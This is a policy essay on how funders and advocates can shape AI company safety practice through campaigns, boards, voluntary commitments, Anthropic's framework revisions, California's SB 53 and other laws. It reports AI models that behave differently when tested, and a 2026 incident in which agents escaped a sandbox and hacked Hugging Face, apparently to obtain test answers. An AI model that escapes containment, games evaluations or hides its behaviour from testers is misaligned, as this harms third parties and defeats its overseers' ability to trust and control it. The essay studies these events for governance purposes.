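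Anthropic's current policy addresses some of Leicht's complaints. Outside reviewers of its risk assessments must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their criticisms, subject to confidentiality. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, must approve the reviewers. However, the policy requires a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model could automate AI research and the public version of its assessment leaves out important information. The chief executive and the responsible officer still normally decide whether to go ahead.

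Evaluators also face a technical problem that better access may not solve. Recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as Rost notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A company could therefore act in good faith on a falsely reassuring result.

### Public campaigns

Campaigners try to make a practice do a company more harm than good. The company's executives decide whether to continue it, and they respond to the threat of losing customers, recruits or political goodwill. Leung cited the 2018 backlash against Google, Amazon and Microsoft over uses of AI that offended the public and their own employees, and said the companies had responded to it.

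Campaigning is easier when a company has made a written promise. When PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office in 2025, it could accuse the company of breaking its word, so it did not have to persuade anyone that safety reports were a good idea. Published rankings of companies may help in the same way. Kogen (2024) studied an index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. The study reviewed internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements information they could use.

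The channel fails when the public doesn't notice or has no means of hurting the company. In *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leicht and Dominik Hermle pointed to Meta, then a leading developer that had published no safety framework. They saw no sign that this had hurt its AI business or drawn serious scrutiny. Campaigns against food companies had an easier task because shoppers can see whether a box of eggs is cage-free, while few chatbot users know how the developer guards against theft of the model.

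### Investors and boards

Small shareholders can ask for information, as Arjuna Capital did at Alphabet, but managers can carry on as before. Large investors have more power because a developer needs their money for its next model. They could in principle demand better safeguards. Some have reason to, since a serious accident would destroy the value of their shares, but they also want a return.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit the power of investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) describe how both companies raise billions from profit-seeking investors, then let self-appointed guardians of the mission override them and decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter think the resulting conflict may prove unmanageable.

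A board can dismiss the chief executive, so in principle it is the strongest channel. Corporate law gives directors wide discretion over how they use this power. It requires them to pay attention to risk and be candid with investors, but does not dictate what they conclude (Gadinis 2026, lecture slides). Persuading a few directors could therefore change a great deal.

To oversee a company, directors need to know what is happening inside it, and most of their information comes from the managers they supervise. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team inside the company that is independent of senior management, checks whether risk controls work and reports directly to the board. A funder could support this by paying someone to design such a team or by training auditors. A related proposal in Lawfare calls for safety units that the chief executive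 does not control, on the ground that a chief executive will otherwise override them.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and most employees threatened to leave. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone. Better information would not have saved the board, because it had the legal authority it needed but did not control the computing power or have the researchers' loyalty. Employees had acted as a check on managers in the Maven protest, but here they helped defeat the board's attempt to do the same.

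### The argument from profit

Leicht and Hermle argue that the failed dismissal was predictable. In their account, training a frontier model costs so much that only large technology companies and a few big investors can fund it. Backers with billions at stake will not fund a developer that might shelve a finished model for altruistic reasons when they could fund a less scrupulous competitor instead. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to act like any other profit-maximising company, whatever its founders believe.

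Leicht and Hermle argue that corporate structures will fail, because executives and investors can rewrite them, and if they don't, the computers and researchers can move to another company. They expect safety frameworks to fail too, because a framework lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to. They also conclude that policy teams at AI companies do corporate lobbying, even if their members came from safety nonprofits. If a proposal would hurt the business, managers can veto it or cut the budget of whoever wrote it, and employees who value their salaries, shares and influence will often avoid writing it. Leicht and Hermle exempt technical safety research, which companies want because reliable products sell.

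A commenter who worked for an organisation promoting self-governance among AI companies replied that if competition punished every voluntary sacrifice, Apple could not pursue carbon neutrality and stay in the lead. Large companies have some room to act on their leaders' values, and many leaders of AI companies worried about the risks long before the public did. A race can also make a company more careful, because an accident shortly before the finish would scare off investors and bring in regulators. Frameworks are harder to drop than the essay suggests, because dropping one looks hypocritical and the teams and procedures built around it tend to persist. A company that advertised its safety practices and then abandoned them might also face claims that it had misled customers or investors.

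The last point has some merit, especially for a company with publicly traded shares. But the deterrent works mainly against quiet breaches, because a company that openly announces a change has not misled anyone about its current practice.

Even if profit comes first, much of what safety advocates want costs a developer little compared with its revenue, and people with access and technical knowledge can get it done quickly. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for testing, though no US law required it. Campaigning for Congress to require the same access might have taken years, and would have needed someone who knew what to ask for. Leicht and Hermle's argument is strongest where safety would mean giving up a major release. It applies much less to the many smaller decisions that a developer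 can make without falling behind its competitors.

### The White House commitments

If both sides are right about their own kind of case, we would expect companies to keep promises that cost them little or make them money, and to neglect the rest. The best available test is the eight commitments that the White House secured from seven companies in July 2023, eight more companies that September, and Apple in July 2024. These included red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments and no system for monitoring them.

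Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, which gave 480 pairs of company and indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored each pair, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned the point only if these documents showed that it had done what it promised.

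The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple was last with 13%. Scores for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
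| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

This roughly fits the argument from profit. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which, as Wang and colleagues observe, the market rewards anyway. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Their paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.) A company that pays for strong security gets only part of the benefit, because weak security endangers everyone.

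But this method cannot show whether a company broke a promise or kept it without saying so publicly. The companies had not agreed to publish most of this information, and a careful company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some companies also scored zero on promises that made little sense for them, such as guarding model weights when they mostly don't develop models. Other scores may be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct went against the promise.

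The 53% score is not an estimate of *k* in the formula, the chance that a company keeps a measure, because it records only what companies had disclosed on one date, not how long a practice lasted. It is also weak evidence about *p*, the change that a campaign or grant brings about. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the early group's high scores partly reflect things those companies would have done without promising anything.

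For anyone worried mainly about catastrophe, the differences between companies are more encouraging than the average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. Those six include the developers whose models matter most. Their higher scores may partly reflect that large companies publish more.

### The promises made in Seoul

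At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers went further and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta also signed, so governments had secured a promise from it that public criticism had not, according to Leicht and Hermle's evidence.

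Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but whether it has kept the last promise is much harder to judge, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. A company can also revise its framework. Anthropic, another signatory, has done so often enough to show how a voluntary commitment changes over time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

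The first version of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions of the framework.

Anthropic's (2026) public log of these changes shows some early slippage. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The standard had previously excluded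 only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Other revisions made the framework stricter or clearer. In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now lists measures that the whole industry should take, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

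This is Leung's collective action problem as it appears to one of the companies that were supposed to lead in solving it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise before the promise had done it any harm of this kind, which makes such pledges less reliable than a withdrawal under pressure would have.

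The policy lists both Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry, and the two differ most for the most dangerous systems. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to show that even attackers backed by leading states are unlikely to steal their models. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on how to reach that level of security. It will also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and grade its own progress. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. It would then hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Companies rarely have clear evidence about their competitors' unreleased models, so this condition may seldom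 be met.

The person who led the revision concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", but defends the change and argues that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Many outsiders saw a broken commitment, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

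Leicht and Hermle predicted that developers would discard their frameworks once these became inconvenient. They were right about the commitment to pause, which could have hurt Anthropic most, but so far they have been wrong about much of the rest. Anthropic has kept the responsible officer and the regular updates from the 2023 version. In February 2026 it kept an earlier promise to publish a report on the risk that its newest model might sabotage its work, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold at which its framework required a similar analysis. Two months after dropping the commitment to pause, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. The board and the trust must also now approve any decision to proceed that rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky. Anthropic would have had little reason to add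 these checks if it had wanted only to free itself from constraint.

One company's history cannot support a precise estimate of *k*, but it suggests using different values for different requests. A reporting channel or testing team that already exists has a fair chance of lasting, because people work in it and it delays no product. A promise to stop at some future point has a much lower chance if competitors have not made the same promise, and a funder should discount it heavily even when the company is sincere. Anthropic supports this view in its own policy, where it says that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

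## Turning safety proposals into enforced law

Anthropic recommends that third parties judge whether developers have made a good enough case for safety, but only a law could impose this on a developer that disagreed. A proposal becomes an effective law in five stages: somebody drafts the text, a legislator sponsors it, the legislature passes it, an executive signs it, and agencies and companies put it into practice. Advocates who help a proposal through the first four stages raise *p* in the formula. Concessions along the way lower *r*, weak enforcement lowers *k*, and delay lowers *t*. All three of these losses occurred in California.

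### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and a third advocacy group sponsored it, which in California means they proposed the bill and campaigned for it with Wiener. Safety groups can help a lot at this stage, because few legislators have staff who could define a frontier model in legal language. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required a yearly outside audit and a kill switch.

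Both chambers passed the bill in August 2024, but the advocates still had to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

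The governor then convened a group of experts, and Wiener used their report in writing a second bill, SB 53. According to a California State Senate press release from Wiener's office, the bill turned companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that would have required outside auditors to check every year whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law contains no such requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the new whistleblower protections to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks.

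Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, saying it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive (Governor of California, 2025). His stated objection to SB 1047 had been that it applied only to developers of the largest models. SB 53 has the same limit but requires less of those developers.

AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists the law's main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services its assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It may not lie about these risks or about whether it follows its framework. The law does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. According to a California Legislature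 analysis, the fullest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, and catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The law firm O'Melveny notes that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Advocates won a duty to publish and a ban on lying, but lost the provision for outside checks.

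### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, almost two years after Wiener introduced SB 1047. The first public complaint came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Because the law holds companies to rules that they write themselves, a company can defend itself more easily if its rules are vague.

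A more serious test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were confined to a sandbox, an environment with almost no connection to the outside. According to KQED, they exploited an unknown flaw in the sandbox's one connected service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to OpenAI's test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack.

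SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but according to KQED, the requirement covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations. Jonathan Snow, an official there, told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

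It makes some sense to exclude evaluations, because testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose and an agency would learn little from a report of every instance. But the exclusion also covered a test that got out of control and harmed another company. Wiener and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had both campaigned for SB 1047. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the incident, and Calvin told Mission Local that it could have started work on mandatory audits and on measures to prevent such losses of control. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found a flaw that OpenAI's own staff had missed, but an auditor could have asked how closely OpenAI watched its tests.

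Advocates can help with the choices made after a law passes, which can open or close gaps like this one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes some that California still faces, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards and government verifies what they say. It will produce useful evidence for later laws only if the state learns of the incidents that matter. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

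California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued under the state's older, general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices.

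No court has ruled on these allegations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. If so, it changed its conduct before any court ordered it to. No penalty under SB 53 itself had become public by early December 2026.

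### New York, Europe and Washington

The table compares California's two bills with New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models and the US president's order against state AI laws.

| Measure | What it compels | Whom it covers | Maximum penalty | Penalties so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047**, vetoed September 2024 | Risk assessments, yearly outside audits, a kill switch | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeat violations | Never took effect |
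| **SB 53**, in force since January 2026 | Published framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Frontier developers, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | None public |
| **RAISE Act**, signed December 2025 | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
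| **EU AI Act**, general-purpose models, duties since August 2025 | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Any company offering such a model in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible only since August 2026 |
| **US order on state AI laws**, December 2025 | Action by federal agencies against state laws | Federal agencies, not developers | None for developers | Not applicable |

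New York's bill lost its strongest provision before it became law. The version that Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote and the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the bar on release, cut the fines and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Advocates can therefore pass laws in several states without gaining much more than they did in the first.

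The European rules have far larger penalties. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. The rules also apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe. But they have taken much longer to become enforceable. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, too recently for any contested case to have concluded.

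Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. During the drafting, safety advocates could press for specific tests and reporting rules, long after the political fight over the Act had ended. Companies may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must still meet the Act's duties.

Europe has also postponed part of the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of these duties had been due in August 2026. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants or controls the safety of a machine. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply because the technical standards were late. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to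 people worried about catastrophe, kept their timetable. The amendment also strengthened the Act by banning apps that create fake nude images of people.

US presidents have done more than Congress to regulate frontier AI, but their orders are easy to undo. In September 2024, Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier AI regulation "is now government policy" in the US. That policy rested mainly on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to notify the government of very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

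In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws, and called for a federal law to override them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost money can make other states hesitate to pass AI laws.

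Congress has discussed replacing state AI safety duties with federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

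A Senate draft from September went further. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither of the two drafts had become law by early December 2026. They are among many proposals, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers.

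A funder judging such a trade has to compare the federal duties with the state laws that would disappear. Those state laws now mostly require disclosure, so a real federal power to block dangerous models would be worth more than all of them. A nationwide federal disclosure rule would be worth about as much as the state laws, minus the value of any stronger laws the states would have passed during the ban. That loss is probably larger after the Hugging Face attack than it was in June.

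### Old powers used on a new industry

Bonta's lawsuit shows that a government can act against a developer without waiting for an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also acted. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. By early December, the investigation had not led to a public penalty.

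Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks.

Enforcing existing law skips drafting, passage and signature, so it can start within weeks of an incident. It also lets an official demand documents that the company would rather not share. Advocates can help by providing evidence and expertise, such as a well-documented complaint or a former employee who can explain a log file. However, consumer protection and nuisance law usually apply after a company has misled or endangered someone. A prosecutor can punish a false promise to test a model, but has a harder case against a company that promised nothing. The next attorney general may also have other priorities.

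### The case against regulation

In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. But he objects that nobody yet knows what kind of industry AI will become. It might sell a cheap commodity, as a utility does, or come to resemble Standard Oil. A rule written for one of these futures could do harm in the other and would be hard to remove, because "regulation invites path dependency".

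Ball gives the example of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change. If a few companies became enormously powerful, these models could be an important check on them. A law designed to stop rogue AI might eliminate open-source models and leave the public more dependent on the companies the law was supposed to restrain. Ball also expects rules based on the amount of computing power used in training to become outdated, and would rather regulate companies than individual models.

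As an alternative, Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that government license private bodies to certify developers. Developers who joined would gain protection from some lawsuits. The private bodies could hire experts and update their standards faster than an agency, and government could revoke the licence of any body that was too lenient.

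The economist John Cochrane is more doubtful about regulators in general. In *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), he argues that nobody foresaw the main social effects of earlier technologies, from the printing press to the internet, so regulators would have tried to prevent the wrong harms. He also argues that regulators lack the necessary information, that the industries they supervise tend to capture them, and that rules about what AI may say could turn into censorship. He prefers to rely on competition, the rule of law and stronger democratic institutions, and to deal with problems as they appear.

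Tyler Cowen, another economist, trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts the government, whichever party is in power. But in Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance*, he predicts that if the government feels it has no control, "it will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants lasting but limited government interference that helps somewhat with safety and gives officials enough control to keep them from seizing more.

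### What the sceptics leave unanswered

These arguments support caution about particular laws better than they support having none. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53 a year later, after the arrival of "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Ball also accepts that markets, insurance and lawsuits may not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and thinks government is best placed to address these risks. The remaining disagreement is about the timing and design of laws. It is large because people who expect dangerous systems within two or three years cannot wait for the industry to settle.

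Cochrane's historical argument is strongest for effects on jobs, speech and politics, where a society can see a harm develop and respond to it, and weaker for irreversible harms. The doubts about regulators' knowledge also apply to catastrophic risks, but they count most against detailed technical rules. Officials would need less technical judgement to halt frontier training than to run a licensing system, so someone who shares Cochrane's low opinion of regulators could consistently prefer a halt, even though it is more drastic.

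Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept much of the sceptics' account of past regulation. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging the use of dirtier fuels. They also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer soon made obsolete. But they argue that government will inevitably step in if AI acquires major military uses, just as nobody would leave ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and that an unprepared government would act in haste. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so they want governments to start now, while holding back from restrictive rules until the need is clear.

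This lets funders act on Ball's uncertainty, because a trained official or a testing laboratory is useful under many possible laws. It also fits Cowen's prediction about a government that feels it has lost control. But the plan depends on someone recognising when to act. A government with excellent evaluators but no legal power to stop a release would need a new law when it had the least time to pass one.

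Three further replies concern things companies cannot supply, however well they behave, and the first is legitimacy. A developer's managers answer to its owners, while the people exposed to the risk may be neither owners nor customers. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Bonta argues in the complaint that people who use computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from "AI companies’ unsafe experiments". Voters can at least remove a government that gets such decisions wrong. For the same reason, Belfield suggests that a joint project of the United States and its allies could build the most advanced AI more legitimately than large technology companies could.

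Law can also cover careless companies. When disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose attract the blame. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have revealed that models had escaped containment, but it may have happened at other companies too. OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out therefore has some merit. Requiring every developer to report would reduce the disadvantage of being candid. Ball's private system, like other voluntary schemes, would leave a gap, because a developer that cares little about lawsuits could decline to join.

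Laws have gaps in coverage too. Smaller companies are exempt from most of SB 53. A state law can also do little about models that anyone can download, and Wiener pointed out to Mission Local that many capable models are already available this way, a lot of them from overseas.

The third is the power to compel evidence. After the July attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An investigator with a subpoena doesn't have to accept such terms. Even so, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than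 blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The voluntary inquiry had produced a detailed public account by late August, while the state was still fighting for documents in November. Subpoenas can reach further than a voluntary inquiry, but the state may need a court to enforce them.

Belfield proposes a stronger way to compel companies, which would apply before any harm occurs. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of scarce, specialised chips, and a government could let companies accumulate these only if they accepted risk assessments, security checks and independent tests. A company that refused would lose the means to train its next model, a penalty harder to treat as a business expense than a $1 million fine. No government has adopted the full scheme, and it would work less well if developers learned to train capable models with far fewer chips.

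### How government-facing work can backfire

Bad rules can stay in force for a long time. Every law in the table uses training compute, training cost or revenue to decide which developers it covers, because legislators need something they can measure before a model exists. Belfield defends compute thresholds for this reason and because they spare small developers. But if capable models become cheap to train, the thresholds will miss some of them, as Newsom warned in his veto message. A funder can reduce this risk by supporting laws that let an agency adjust the threshold, though that also gives the agency more power.

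Large companies may also capture the rules. The more realistic worry is that they will use their influence to keep the duties light, as they appear to have done with the audits. The usual worry, that compliance costs will drive out small competitors, doesn't fit SB 53 well because its full duties begin at $500 million in revenue. People can also carry a company's outlook into government without any lobbying, because so few people understand frontier AI. For example, of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one now works at the California office that receives SB 53 reports, one at Anthropic and two at Coefficient Giving, while Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and their knowledge probably improved the report. But a state has few experts to call on who have no past or future ties to the companies or to safety funders.

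If regulation becomes a partisan cause, each change of government could undo it, as happened to Biden's order. So far, support and opposition have not split neatly by party. The House draft has a sponsor from each party, and the attorneys general who sued OpenAI are a Democrat in California and a Republican in Florida. Democrats in Congress and a Democratic governor helped to stop SB 1047. Advocates could lose this advantage if they tie their proposals closely to one party.

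The most serious danger is that officials will use state power against a company for reasons that have little to do with safety. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions.

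The courts have disagreed about the result. In August, a federal court in California found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

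No AI safety law gave the Pentagon this power, so abandoning safety legislation would not have protected Anthropic. But the case supports Cowen's distrust of government, because officials penalised a company for trying to keep limits on the use of its own model. The Senate draft would let the government block models it considered unsafe. An administration in dispute with a developer might be tempted to find that developer's next model unsafe, or to let a friendlier company's model through.

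Advocates of such a power can reduce this risk by asking for a law with published criteria, a decision-maker whom the president cannot easily dismiss, and a quick appeal to a court that sees the technical evidence. These protections would also give a reckless developer more ways to delay a justified order, so a funder who supports the power has to decide whether an unjustified order or a delay to a justified one would be worse.

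## What spending on lobbying and elections buys

Only legislators can create such a power, and both AI companies and safety donors spend money to influence them. Money can buy access to a legislator or to the aide drafting a bill, and it can change who wins an election. The threat of spending can also lead some candidates to avoid the subject of AI for fear of making a rich enemy.

Besides helping short-staffed offices with drafting, a lobbyist who visits every week hears of an amendment early enough to change it.

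Election spending can deter politicians from opposing an industry, and a group needs to spend less when they believe its threats, because it doesn't have to carry them out. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method that Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, used in 2024. It raised a very large sum, spent it against candidates who favoured regulation, and rewarded allies in both parties. Leading the Future copied this approach for AI in August 2025, starting with about $100 million. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that Leading the Future would oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

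Such a threat can also bring in money for the other side. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, began giving to candidates after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would otherwise say nothing about AI.

### What the law allows

| Channel | Limit | What the money can do | What the public can see |
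|---|---|---|---|
| **Lobbying** | None for companies and 501(c)(4) groups; 501(c)(3) groups may do only a little | Put a case to legislators and officials | Total spending |
| **Gift to a candidate** | $3,500 per person for the primary and $3,500 for the general election; US citizens and permanent residents only | Anything the campaign needs, including staff and rallies | Donors who give $200 or more |
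| **Super PAC** | None | Support or attack candidates, without coordinating with any campaign | Donors, though one of them may be a 501(c)(4) that keeps its own donors secret |

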